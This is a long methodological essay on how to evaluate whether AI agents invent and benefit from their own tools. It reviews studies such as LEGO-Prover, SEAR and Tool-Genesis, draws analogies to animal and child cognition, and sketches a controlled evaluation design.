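
Suppose a stored script contains the line "total = sum ( amounts )", which has six items, counting the symbols. A later script contains "grand total = sum ( prices )". Turning the first line into the second takes one replacement, "prices" for "amounts", and the added word "grand" is not counted. The similarity is 1 − 1/6, or 83%.

Like overlap with public code, high similarity can arise without copying. Because the similarity measure doesn't penalize additions, a long solution can even match a lemma through words scattered across several lines. The researchers therefore needed to know how similar a lemma and a solution would be if the prover had never seen the lemma. To estimate this, they compared solutions with lemmas that the same system had written for the same problems but had not shown to the prover. They also compared solutions with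 unrelated lemmas written by humans.

At high levels of similarity, lemmas that the prover had seen matched a solution more often than unseen lemmas did, which is evidence of soft use. The difference disappeared when the researchers counted only lemmas that matched two different solutions. They also found no direct reuse. Of 273 successful proofs by three models, 19 contained a lemma copied word for word, but no lemma appeared word for word in two proofs.

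The search that chose lemmas for the prover was one reason for the limited reuse. For some problems, it returned none of the lemmas it returned for other problems, so the prover could not reuse any.

### What happened at equal cost

LEGO-Prover still scored higher with most of the models tested than Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that asks a model to convert the proof directly and keeps no library. The original comparison gave both methods the same number of attempts, but a LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much with GPT-4o and 14 times as much with o3-mini, because the evolver ran at the same time and the prover itself worked in two stages.

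A budget-matched comparison gives both systems the same total resources. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues used the price of the models' text as a proxy for computation, and reduced the number of attempts LEGO-Prover made until both systems cost the same.

| Model and problems | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, full test set | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
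| GPT-4o, 20% sample | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o, 10% sample | 25.0% | 29.2% | 22.2% |
| o3-mini, 10% sample | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

At equal cost, LEGO-Prover's advantage disappeared. A library might need time to become useful, so the researchers also ran the simpler method for longer, until it cost about as much as a full run of LEGO-Prover. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the simpler method matched or beat LEGO-Prover throughout. They could not afford this longer run with o3-mini. The samples are small, but the four comparisons are consistent, and the absence of reuse is an independent reason to doubt that the library was responsible for the gains.

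Extra attempts can raise a success rate a great deal. If an agent solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time will succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time, without having learned anything.

### Repeated attempts in newer agents

Many developers now let agents revise their whole harness, meaning the instructions, tools, memory and control code around the model. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether such revision beats simply trying again. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, and allowed each method five rounds. The table shows averages for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the last column, the method could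 check its answers with the benchmark's own tests, and a task counts as solved if any round solved it.

| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| A single attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| One attempt and four revisions of the answer | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Repeated revision of a harness shared by all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |

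Revising the harness when tests are available appears to add 11 points over a single attempt, while five separate attempts add 14. The researchers also revised the harness on 45 of the tasks, chose the best version on ten others, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after the revisions.

The original harness already had a command line, which is enough for most of these tasks, so there may have been little to improve. The researchers therefore turned to ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 visual games whose rules the agent must discover. The agent revised its harness separately for each game. Scores depend on how efficiently the agent plays compared with people.

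| What the agent could change | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in its harness | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Its memory, skills, tools and other parts of the harness | 77.5 | 38.2 |

The improvement from the second row to the third is good evidence that tools and skills helped, because the agents in the second row could already keep notes. For example, agents wrote tools that compared successive images of the game. All three conditions had a limit of 2,000 actions, but they may have used different amounts of computation. Each agent wrote its tools for the game it was playing, so the result supports reuse within a game but doesn't show whether the tools would help in another.

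A model can seem to improve even when it has not changed. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-8B 128 attempts at each of a set of competition mathematics problems. On 25 of the problems, every attempt failed. When they tested the same model again, with no training in between, it solved seven of those 25 at least once. The study concerns methods that retrain a model, but someone who had added a skill library between the two tests could have mistakenly credited the library with seven new solutions.

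### Five controls for a self-improving agent

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is the most thorough attempt to rule out such explanations. It studied agents that write programs to control robots. Given a task such as putting a banana in a bowl, an agent writes a program, runs it, examines what went wrong and revises it. The agent keeps a library of code and written notes between tasks. The study covers seven models, 330 simulated tasks and five tasks on real robot arms, with a total agent running time of more than four years.

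The researchers list five ways in which such an agent can look better than it is, and pair each with a control.

| Other reason for a rising score | Control |
|---|---|
| More attempts | Compare one long session with the best of three short ones, and runs that keep a library with runs that do not |
| Familiar tasks | Test on starting positions that the agent has not seen, and then on tasks further from its practice |
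| Information that a real robot would lack | Have a separate judge grade the finished program, using data and grading rules that the agent cannot reach |
| Luck | Repeat the whole run three times, including the building of the library |
| A larger budget | Give every condition the same development time, and record the computing used |

Two of the controls are incomplete. The third control did not fully exclude the explanation it was meant to rule out, because agents found some of the information that the judge was supposed to hide. The budget control matches elapsed time but not computation. LEGO-Prover's hidden computation came largely from a second process running in parallel, so matching elapsed time would not have exposed it.

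### Separating a longer session from an inherited library

The first control uses three conditions. In "Vanilla", the agent starts every task with an empty library and works for one full session, which lasts two hours on RoboLab, the hardest group of tasks. In "best-of-3", it also starts with an empty library, but makes three fresh attempts of 40 minutes each and keeps the program that does best on a set of validation trials. In "Lineage", it has one full session and a library that it has built up over earlier tasks. The advantage of Lineage over best-of-3 then splits into two parts:

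Lineage − best-of-3 = (Vanilla − best-of-3) + (Lineage − Vanilla)

The first bracket is the effect of one long session instead of three short ones, and the second is the effect of the library. The equation is true by definition, since Vanilla cancels out. These are the results on RoboLab for the four models that completed it in all three conditions:

| Model | Best-of-3 | Vanilla | Lineage | Effect of a long session | Effect of the library |
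|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 61.9% | 68.0% | +4.8 | +6.1 |
| Kimi-k3 | 6.4% | 30.1% | 51.9% | +23.7 | +21.8 |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 21.1% | 18.3% | 20.3% | −2.8 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 48.5% | 46.9% | 42.4% | −1.6 | −4.5 |

Kimi-k3 with its library beat best-of-3 by 45.5 points, but comparison with the Vanilla condition shows that more than half of that gain came from the longer session.

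The value of a long session depended mostly on how soon a model first succeeded. In successful runs, GPT-5.6-sol took a median of 21 minutes, well within a 40-minute attempt, so three short attempts did slightly better than one long session. Kimi-k3 took a median of 88 minutes and submitted a program in only 10% of its short attempts, compared with 68% of its long sessions. Best-of-3 is therefore a weak baseline for a slow model, and an evaluator needs to make each attempt long enough for the agent to submit a program.

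### Where a library helped

Wang and colleagues compared Lineage with Vanilla for five models on five groups of simulated tasks, which gives 25 combinations. The library added an average of 12.0 percentage points where a model's success rate without it was between 30% and 80%. It added 0.9 points where that rate was above 80%, and 3.0 points where it was below 30%.

The gains at the top are small because little remained to improve. The researchers point out that the models at the bottom seldom reused what they had saved. DeepSeek-v4-flash loaded library code in only 20% of its RoboLab programs. But the bottom range, below 30%, contains only two of the 25 combinations, so there is little evidence that libraries help weak models less. The middle range contains 15 combinations. Its largest gain, 46.6 points for Gemini-3.6-flash on tasks with hidden hardware faults, comes from two library runs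 with very different scores. Without that case, the average gain in the middle range falls to 9.5 points.

To check how much of the benefit could be luck, the researchers looked at 276 cases in which a model had failed a task completely in two runs without a library. The model then had some success in 32.5% of runs with a library, compared with 22.5% of third runs without one. Running the agent again without a library would therefore have produced more than two-thirds as many successes, so the ten-point difference is a better estimate of what the library added than the full 32.5%.

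Unlike LEGO-Prover, some of these agents clearly reused their tools. Over the first half of RoboLab, Claude Opus 5's programs loaded 202 different skills a total of 660 times across three runs. One skill, for pinching the rim of a bowl too wide for the gripper, appeared in 66 later programs.

One task, in which Kimi-k3 had to put a Rubik's cube and a banana in a bowl, shows how a stored skill can change the result. Without a library, its program turned the gripper to match the banana's recorded orientation, the fingers came down on top of the fruit, and all ten trials failed. With the library, it called a skill from an earlier banana task that finds the fruit's long axis and grips across it, and all ten trials succeeded.

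The order of the tasks may also matter. Agents in the Lineage condition worked through the task groups in a fixed order, starting with the easiest. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) re-examines two methods in which an agent keeps written notes from a stream of tasks. When the tasks were shuffled, performance fell by 4.5% instead of rising by the expected 1.5%. The gains in SEAR might also shrink if the hard tasks came first, since the agents would have fewer successes to save.

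### Whose library the agent inherits

GPT-5.6-sol did worse on RoboLab with its own library than with none. The researchers then gave it libraries that other models had written. For each task, they used the library as it stood before the other model attempted that task, so GPT-5.6-sol could not inherit a solution to it.

| Library | GPT-5.6-sol's success on RoboLab |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Its own | 42.4% |
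| Kimi-k3's | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 5's | 60.6% |

GPT-5.6-sol could therefore benefit from a library but had not written a good one. Its own library consisted mostly of recipes for locating objects, with few checks on whether a grasp had worked. In the failures the researchers inspected, GPT-5.6-sol reused measurements from earlier tasks and kept adjusting them after they had failed in a new scene. Kimi-k3's library held more general routines for gripping. The researchers used one selected library from each of the other models, so another of Opus's libraries might have helped less.

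A success rate with and without a library combines the ability to write useful tools with the ability to benefit from them. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, separated the two by having one model solve tasks while another wrote skills and notes from the records of its attempts. (Wang and colleagues cite this study as evidence that apparent self-improvement is often lucky resampling, but its experiments address this other question. The comparison by Wang, Zhu and colleagues is better evidence about resampling.)

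Lin and colleagues, like SEAR, found that moderately capable models benefit most. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B's score rose by 19.3 points, compared with 2.6 for the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.4 for the weaker Qwen3-32B. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried three writers for each solver and reported the largest gain.

They also measured why weak models gained so little on another benchmark. Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in 25% of its runs and, when it did, followed the instructions only 14% of the time, as judged by another model. Opus 4.6 loaded one in 96% of runs and followed it 76% of the time. Qwen3-235B loaded skills as often as Opus but followed them only 35% of the time, so counting loaded skills would not have shown the difference between the two.

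The two studies disagree about how much it matters which model writes the stored skills. In SEAR, GPT-5.6-sol scored 18 points higher when its own library was replaced with Opus's. Lin and colleagues found that skills from the best and worst writers led to scores that differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, and that a model with 9 billion parameters wrote skills about as useful as those of Opus 4.6. The results probably differ because Lin and colleagues' writers all worked from the solving model's attempts, while each library in SEAR recorded the attempts of the model that wrote it. GPT-5.6-sol may therefore have gained as much from Opus's successful attempts as from its writing.

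### How much of a solution comes from the library

A record of which skills an agent loaded doesn't show how much they contributed. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared every line of the agents' first programs for five robot tasks with a library the researchers had supplied, and counted lines with no match as new. The agents had not made the tools in this library, so the study tests reuse but not invention.

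New code made up 24% of the lines for Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting, 12% for Fable 5.1, and between 4% and 7% for Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra. All six models began with success rates between 38% and 45%. After two rounds of feedback, Opus 5 reached 74% and Fable 5.1 reached 64%, while the other four ended between 44% and 48%.

The models that copied most from the library improved least. The researchers interpret this as a difference between models that stay within the library's contents and models that build on them. That may be right, but six models are too few to establish it, and a model that is better at repairing programs may also write more new code for unrelated reasons. The matching also counts a library line with one changed number as new, so some of the "new" code may be soft reuse. The edit-distance measure from the LEGO-Prover study could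 distinguish soft reuse from new code.

Removing part of a stored tool gives more direct evidence of what that part contributes. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe RoboSkill, a system that saves written advice and code after a robot task. They gave agents a skill from an earlier session on the same task, with or without its code. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on its first try 67.5% of the time with the code, 15.0% with the advice alone, and 27.5% with no skill. For Opus 5, the code made almost no difference to success (67.5% against 70.0%).

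They also tested a skill from a different task, which is closer to what a library is for.

| | First-try success without a skill | First-try success with another task's skill | Average time without | Average time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 44% | 86 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Opus 5 | 60% | 56% | 77 minutes | 44 minutes |

Each percentage comes from 50 runs, so Sol gained seven successes and Opus lost two, a loss that could easily be chance. The time savings are more consistent, and a comparison of success rates would not have shown them. But the times exclude the earlier session that produced the skill, so a single reuse may have saved less time than the skill took to make.

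### How far the benefit reached

A library is most useful if it helps with tasks unlike those that produced it. SEAR evaluates Opus 5's programs in four simulated tests, each less like the practice tasks than the one before.

| Test | Success |
|---|---|
| New starting positions for practised tasks | 87.8% |
| The same tasks with changed scenes or faulty hardware | 59.7% |
| New tasks in the same simulator | 33.3% |
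| New tasks in a different simulator | 28.7% |

Factors other than distance also contributed to the fall. In the first two tests, the researchers ran finished programs without further changes. In the last two, the agent explored the new scenes without instructions or a judge, and wrote its program only after it received the task. The tasks in the different simulator were also the hardest in the study. Even with two hours of practice on each task, Opus solved only 61.9% without a library. A fifth test, on real robots, began with an empty library, so it measures practice on the robot rather than transfer to it.

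Programs that Opus had written for the original tasks succeeded about 90% of the time when the hardware fault left the main camera in place, because they located the object again before each movement. When the camera moved, success fell to 9%. Programs written without a library showed the same pattern, so the weakness came from relying on a fixed camera position, not from anything the agent had inherited.

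General routines carried over better than solutions to particular tasks. In one run, Opus built a single program intended to handle any instruction, and the researchers froze copies of it at four stages as Opus explored more scenes. Over those stages, the program's success rate on 12 unexplored scenes rose from 5.8% to 22.5%. At the last stage, it completed 52% of the tasks in those scenes that needed only routines already working elsewhere, but 1% of those that needed a routine not yet shown to work, such as taking an object out of a container. We would expect this pattern if the gain came from the stored routines, although the evidence comes from only one run.

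Practice can also make a tool seem more general than it is. On the real robots, the agent had to reset the scene itself after each attempt, and practice ended after ten successes in a row. Six practice runs reached that point. When a person then set up ten new scenes for each of the six resulting programs, one program succeeded in all ten, and two succeeded in only four each. The agents' own resets had rarely produced difficult starting positions. In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block into place, only 10 of Opus's 64 practice starts required turning the block more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes.

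### Reusing a mistake

A library preserves errors as well as useful routines. In one of the SEAR runs without a judge, Opus 5 had to decide for itself whether an attempt had worked. In its first session, it wrote a program to check whether an object had reached the right place and tested the program on 16 attempts. Three of these were failures, and in all three the object had not moved at all, so the tests did not include an object that moved but ended up in the wrong place.

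The checker reported success in 699 later attempts and was wrong in 91% of them. Because the agent stopped when the checker reported success, 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. The agent also saved the checker's verdict in its notes as a fact, and it carried over to every later session. That run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

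The checker was among the most reused tools in the study, however reuse is counted. Three runs are too few to prove that it caused the low score, since runs with the same set-up often ended with very different scores. An evaluator could test whether it did by restarting the later sessions from the same saved state with only the checker and its note removed.

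## When failure does not show inability

Someone who saw only the Opus 5 run with the faulty checker would have underestimated the model, since its other runs did much better. Most controls for tool-making don't prevent this mistake, because they test whether a success is genuine.

Psychologists distinguish competence from performance. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without the competence, while one who panics may have the competence and still perform badly. Psychologists studying people apply the distinction to both successes and failures, but Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers use it almost only to discount successes.

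### Checking that a capable subject can pass

A positive control checks that a subject known to have the ability passes the test. The upside-down trap tube fails this check because human adults who understand holes still avoid the harmless trap.

The check also shows how strongly a failure counts as evidence against ability. Suppose capable subjects fail a test 70% of the time and incapable ones fail it 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a failure is then 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, so a failure lowers the odds that a subject is capable by about a quarter. If capable subjects failed only 5% of the time, a failure would divide those odds by 19.

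Clark and Leavens (2019), in *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions*, ran a positive control on a comparison between dogs and apes. In the object-choice task, a person points at one of several cups and the animal has to choose it. Researchers test apes in cages for safety but usually test dogs without a barrier, so Clark and Leavens put dogs in a child's playpen. When they tested the same dogs with and without the playpen, the dogs followed the pointing equally well, though they more often chose no cup when they were inside it. When they compared separate groups, the dogs in the playpen did no better than chance. These mixed results are a reason to doubt that an ape's failure behind bars reflects an inability to understand pointing.

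An evaluator testing an AI agent can start by checking the grader with a tool that is known to work, since faulty software can lower the agent's score. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* reports errors in how the original programs for older tool-making systems read code written by the small model Qwen3-4B. Fixing these errors raised the average score on ten unfamiliar kinds of problem from 40.6% to 55.9% for one system, TroVE, and from 48.7% to 65.1% for another, KTCE. The same model scored 55.7% when it reasoned without tools, so before the fix both systems seemed to do worse than having no tools at all. Afterwards, TroVE matched the score without tools and KTCE beat it by about nine points.

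### Dogs that followed the container

In the hidden-object test described earlier, an experimenter moved a reward in a container and then took it out, and the container distracted the dogs. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) cites a 2014 experiment by Corsin Müller and colleagues in which such a container lowered dogs' scores even in visible displacement tasks. Dogs are normally good at these tasks, so the experiment works as a positive control, showing that the container can cause failures in animals that have the ability.

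*What do dogs know about hidden objects?* reports that dogs search accurately when the task is simpler. In one version, the experimenter hides an object in one of two containers fixed to opposite ends of a beam, then turns the beam 90 degrees. This removes the distraction, but it also makes the task easier in another way, because the object stays in its container and a dog that follows the container will find it. Success shows that the dog can track a hidden object as it moves, but not that it can infer that someone has taken the object out of the container.

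Zentall and Pattison report in *Now You See It, Now You Don’t* (2016) that dogs remember where a hidden object has moved and also pass violation-of-expectation tests, which measure an animal's reaction to an outcome that should be impossible. Several tests with different demands are better evidence than one corrected test, because the same distraction is unlikely to affect them all.

### Children who did not think of a hook

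Children have a similar problem with a version of Betty the crow's bucket task that uses a pipe cleaner instead of wire and a sticker instead of food. *Making tools isn't child's play* (Beck, Apperly and colleagues, 2011) found that children aged four to seven chose a hook when offered ready-made tools, but that children aged three to five consistently failed to make one. In *Is tool-making knowledge robust over time and across problems?* (Beck, Cutting and colleagues, 2014), only 7% of four- to five-year-olds and 36% of five- to six-year-olds made a hook unaided. Rawlings (2022) reports that almost a third of 11-year-olds failed.

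Researchers tested several explanations for the children's failure. Nearly all the children made a hook after watching an adult make one, so their hands were not too clumsy. Telling them to "make something" didn't help, which suggests they already knew they were allowed to change the pipe cleaner. Suggesting that they try a different strategy didn't help either.

In *The Puzzling Difficulty of Tool Innovation*, Cutting, Apperly and colleagues (2014) gave 110 children one piece of knowledge at a time to find out which piece they were missing. Half of the children first practised bending a pipe cleaner around a pen. Children who then failed the task saw a finished hook, but not how to make it, and tried again.

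| Age | Practised bending | Made a hook unaided | Made one after seeing a hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | Yes | 0 of 27 | 10 of 27 |
| 4 to 5 | No | 2 of 26 | 6 of 24 |
| 5 to 6 | Yes | 7 of 29 | 18 of 22 |
| 5 to 6 | No | 4 of 28 | 9 of 24 |

Practice alone made no significant difference, but practice followed by the sight of a hook worked well among the older children. Cutting and colleagues concluded that the older children could combine the two pieces of knowledge but struggled to recall them, while the younger children could not combine them even when they had both.

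Whalley, Cutting and Beck (2017), in *The effect of prior experience on children's tool innovation*, found that this conclusion was too pessimistic about the younger children. They let 15 four- and five-year-olds lift the bucket with a ready-made hook before giving them a straight pipe cleaner. Nine of them made a hook on the first trial, compared with none of the 13 children who had not used the ready-made hook. In a later experiment, 17 of 24 children in this age group succeeded after using a hook, compared with 7 of 23 who had only seen one. Whalley and colleagues concluded that the hardest part for children is thinking of the hook.

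This also changes the comparison with birds. Betty and the rooks had used ready-made hooks before they made their own, but the children in the 2011 study had not. Most of the young children with similar experience succeeded too.

However, a child who has used a hook no longer has to invent one. The children succeeded after this experience because it gave them the idea, and coming up with the idea is part of what an invention test measures. The experiments show that most of these children could make a hook, but not that they had a hidden ability to invent one.

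### Numbers split in the wrong places

Language models' errors in long sums came partly from how they split numbers into tokens. Voudouris and colleagues note that a model processes "100" or "99" as a single token because these sequences are common. Longer numbers have to be split, and where they are split affects the model's accuracy.

Suppose a model splits numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, and 89012 becomes 890 and 12. Here "123" stands for 1,230,000 and "890" for 89,000, so the model can't add matching chunks until it has worked out how long each number is. Splitting from the right gives 1, 234 and 567 for the longer number and 89 and 012 for the shorter one, so the chunks line up like the columns in a written sum.

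If splitting numbers from the left causes the errors, the model should fail more often on sums that gain a digit. In 5678 + 1234 = 6912, the numbers split into 567 and 8, 123 and 4, and 691 and 2, so the chunks line up. But 5678 + 7890 = 13568 gains a digit, so the answer splits into 135 and 68, which don't line up with the chunks of the numbers being added. If the splits are the cause, writing the numbers with commas, which encourages splits from the right, should also help. The commas give the model no information about the answer, so if its scores rise, it must already have had some ability to add.

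The improvement that Voudouris and colleagues report comes from 2024 work by Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse. The models they tested are now old, but current agents could have similar trouble with other formats, such as wide tables or long file names.

### Demands that mask an ability

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the general mistake of assuming that a model's failure always means it lacks the ability, when something else may have caused the failure. They treat this as a form of human-centred bias, because a demand that is trivial for people may be hard for a model. The other form they describe is mechanistic chauvinism, discussed earlier, which is related to Buckner's anthropofabulation but concerns how a model reaches its answer.

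An agent can fail a test because of an auxiliary task demand, a requirement that lowers performance but is separate from the ability being tested. For example, Hu and Frank used two methods to test whether language models were sensitive to grammar. They asked models which of two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", was better English. They also measured directly which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. Models often did better on the direct measure, because a model can be sensitive to grammar without being good at answering questions about it.

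Unequal preparation can have the same effect. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen gave models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting. In the crow studies, by contrast, the birds had more relevant experience than the children.

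A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. In one problem, someone put glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because something was too big. The model had to fill in the word for what was too big. After a few rounds of processing, it favoured "jars". With the same knowledge but more rounds, it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

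It isn't always clear whether a demand is separate from the ability being tested. The dispute over letter puzzles was about whether counting positions was an extra demand. Noticing that a tool would help is an extra demand if the claim is that an agent can build tools, but it is part of the ability if the claim is that the agent invents them unprompted. An evaluator therefore has to state the claim before deciding which demands can excuse a failure.

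### When an excuse is legitimate

If an agent fails to build a tool, someone who believes it has the ability can blame the prompt. If a better prompt doesn't help, they can blame the time limit, then the programming language, then the tone of the instructions. If every failure can be excused this way, no test can count against the claim that the agent has the ability. A sceptic's explanation that allows every outcome has the same weakness.

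An excuse for a failure is legitimate if its defender predicts that a specific change will restore performance, and drops the excuse if the change doesn't work. The subject must also still have to do whatever the claim is about after the change. Adding commas to the numbers in a sum meets this condition, because the subject still has to do the addition. Showing a child a ready-made hook meets it if the claim is that the child can make a hook, but not if the claim is that the child can think of one.

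The prediction is stronger if it also includes a case where the change should have no effect. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent leaves invoices out of its total, perhaps because the test environment listed only the first twenty of its forty files. If so, showing the whole list should fix the total but make no difference on a job with only fifteen files. If the agent improves equally on both jobs, something else probably helped, such as an extra attempt.

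Animal researchers often attribute failure to low motivation, which is difficult to test. Laumer and colleagues report that most of their cockatoos tried the wire a few times and soon lost motivation. These birds might have made hooks if they had continued, or they might have stopped because they had no idea what to do. The researchers did rule out difficulty lifting the bucket for most of the birds trained with ready-made hooks. These birds could lift it at once when the hook was already in its handle, but they still didn't bend a wire into a hook afterwards. An AI agent that stops early is easier to test, because the evaluator can restart it from the same point with an instruction to continue.

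### Tool-Genesis and the chance to repair

*Tool-Genesis* (March 2026) shows how much a score can depend on test conditions. It includes 86 tool servers, which offer 508 tools in 24 subject areas, with 2,150 tasks and 9,441 tests built around them. A model receives a description of what is needed, without the tools' names or inputs, and must write its own server.

The benchmark scores each server at four levels. The first checks whether the server starts, responds and has a validly formatted list of tools. The second compares the tools' names and inputs with those of the original server's tools. The third runs the tools on test inputs, including unusual and invalid ones. At the fourth level, another AI agent tries to complete tasks with the new tools.

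The researchers tested models under two conditions. In one, the model wrote everything in a single pass. In the other, it had up to ten steps in which it could run its code, see the errors and make repairs. The table lists the single-pass score, then the score with repair, for five of the 14 models.

| Model | Working servers | Strict tests | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.759 → 0.941 | 0.161 → 0.246 | 0.372 → 0.604 |
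| GPT-4.1 | 0.738 → 0.756 | 0.129 → 0.145 | 0.330 → 0.433 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.140 → 0.977 | 0.037 → 0.255 | 0.103 → 0.581 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.012 → 0.964 | 0.000 → 0.180 | 0.012 → 0.472 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.000 → 0.326 | 0.000 → 0.058 | 0.000 → 0.181 |

Gemini 3 Flash came third of the 14 models for task success with repair, but a single-pass test would have ranked it 11th. Claude Haiku 3.5 seemed almost unable to write a server, yet nearly all its servers worked once it could run them. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores will be out of date, but the same comparison would be useful for newer models.

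The excuse that a model could write a working server if it could run its code therefore holds for Gemini and Haiku. But it explains only part of their failures, since Gemini still scored 0.255 on the strict tests. If we assume that broken servers scored zero, Gemini averaged about 0.26 per working server on those tests, with or without repair. Repair seems mainly to have got servers running and not to have made their answers much more accurate. But the servers that worked in a single pass were probably the easier ones, so this comparison could hide some improvement.

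The ten-step condition also allows more computation than the single-pass condition. If each single-pass attempt by Gemini had an independent 14% chance of producing a working server, ten attempts would produce at least one 78% of the time. Real attempts would not be independent, since some servers are harder to write than others, so the true figure would be lower. An evaluator could measure that figure by giving the model ten fresh attempts without error messages, then running all ten and keeping the best.

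Qwen3-8B, a small model, improved much more when it could run and repair its code than when it was trained on successful examples. Training on 500 examples raised the share of servers that worked in a single pass from 1.2% to 4.7%. Without that training, the model reached 69.4% when it could run and repair its code.

### Comparing the new tools with reference tools

A low task score could also mean that the agent using the tools was weak. *Tool-Genesis* addresses this by giving the same agent, based on Qwen3-14B, the original server as well as the new one. A language model judges both attempts at each task. If the agent solved 60 of 100 tasks with the original tools and 45 with the new ones, the new tools would be 75% as useful to it. If the agent also failed with the original tools, its failure with the new ones would be weak evidence about their quality.

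The reference tools are thus a positive control, but the results table doesn't give the agent's scores with them. The paper's formula for the comparison must also contain a mistake, because it gives a score of zero when both sets of tools succeed completely. It is therefore unclear whether Gemini's 0.581 is a share of all tasks or a share of what the original tools achieved.

Comparison with the reference tools can also make a good design score badly. The second level of scoring rewards resemblance to the original server, so a model that replaces six narrow tools with one flexible tool will lose marks even if the new tool works. At the third level, half of each test's score depends on the structure of the output, including its field names. A tool that returns the right price under "cost" instead of "price" could lose marks, even though the model had no way of knowing which name was expected.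 Task success is a fairer measure of such a tool, because the agent can read the new names before using it.

### Reporting the best performance found

Elicitation is the search for the prompts, tools and settings that bring out what a model can do. An evaluator who claims that an agent can't make a tool should report the best performance found under reasonable conditions, and describe those conditions. For GPT-5.1, the evaluator would report both 0.604 with up to ten steps for running and repairing code and 0.372 for a single pass, along with any other prompts and budgets tried, including those that made no difference.

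"Reasonable" should cover the help a competent user would normally give, such as a working programming environment and enough time to finish. Kimi-k3's 40-minute attempts at the robot tasks, for instance, were usually too short. The help should not include the tool or its name. If a model calls a tool only after someone tells it that one exists, this shows it can use the tool, but not that it would look for one.

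A company that wants to know whether its agents will write their own tools needs the result under its usual instructions, while someone assessing what a determined user could get a model to do needs its best result. Reporting both also separates what an agent can do from what it tends to do.

Searching for the best conditions can exaggerate an ability, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. If an evaluator tests 20 prompts on 20 tasks each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 50%, the best prompt will probably score around 70%. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

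## Putting the controls together in one evaluation

Most of these controls rule out only one explanation for a success, so an evaluator has to run several of them on the same tasks before claiming that an agent invents tools and benefits from keeping them.

### The tasks and the conditions

Suppose an evaluator invents a format for a warehouse's stock records. Most lines name a bin and give the change in its stock. A line that starts with @ swaps the contents of two bins. In a later version of the format, the same line moves the first bin's contents into the second.

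| Line | Stock if @ means "swap" | Stock if @ means "pour" |
|---|---|---|
| A +5 | A 5, C 0 | A 5, C 0 |
| C +2 | A 5, C 2 | A 5, C 2 |
| @ A C | A 2, C 5 | A 0, C 7 |
| A +1 | A 3, C 5 | A 1, C 7 |

A coding agent receives a description of the format and six files with thousands of lines each, and has to report the final stock of every bin. The description states the rules outright because the claim is that the agent can make a tool to fit a requirement, not that it can decipher a format. Two short practice files come with the correct answers. The instructions don't mention tools. The agent starts each file in a new conversation, so it can reuse a tool only if it saved it in its skill library.

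The six files and their variants make up one task family. Other families use other rules, such as a line that cancels the last change to a bin. A program can generate the files and compute the answers. The training tasks in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* also have exact answers and adjustable difficulty, so a tool that a model writes from easy examples has to work on hard ones without changes. The evaluator can apply the same test by making the last three files longer and running the agent's saved tool on them unchanged.

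| Condition | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| Original | All six files, and a library that it builds as it goes |
| Relabelled | The same, but with arbitrary letters in place of words such as "bin" and "stock" |
| Changed principle | The last three files and its own library, but @ now means "pour" |
| Tool not needed | The first three files, each ending with a correct list of final stocks |
| Library removed | The last three files and an empty library |
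| Another agent's library | The last three files and a library that a different model built on the first three |
| Equal-budget restarts | The last three files and no library, but as much computation as the original condition used for all six, divided among fresh attempts |

As in *Lomekwi*, the evaluator draws new labels for every run so that a helpful chance association with a label doesn't carry over between runs. The restarts follow SEAR, the robot study by Wang and colleagues, but the evaluator matches them by computation instead of hours.

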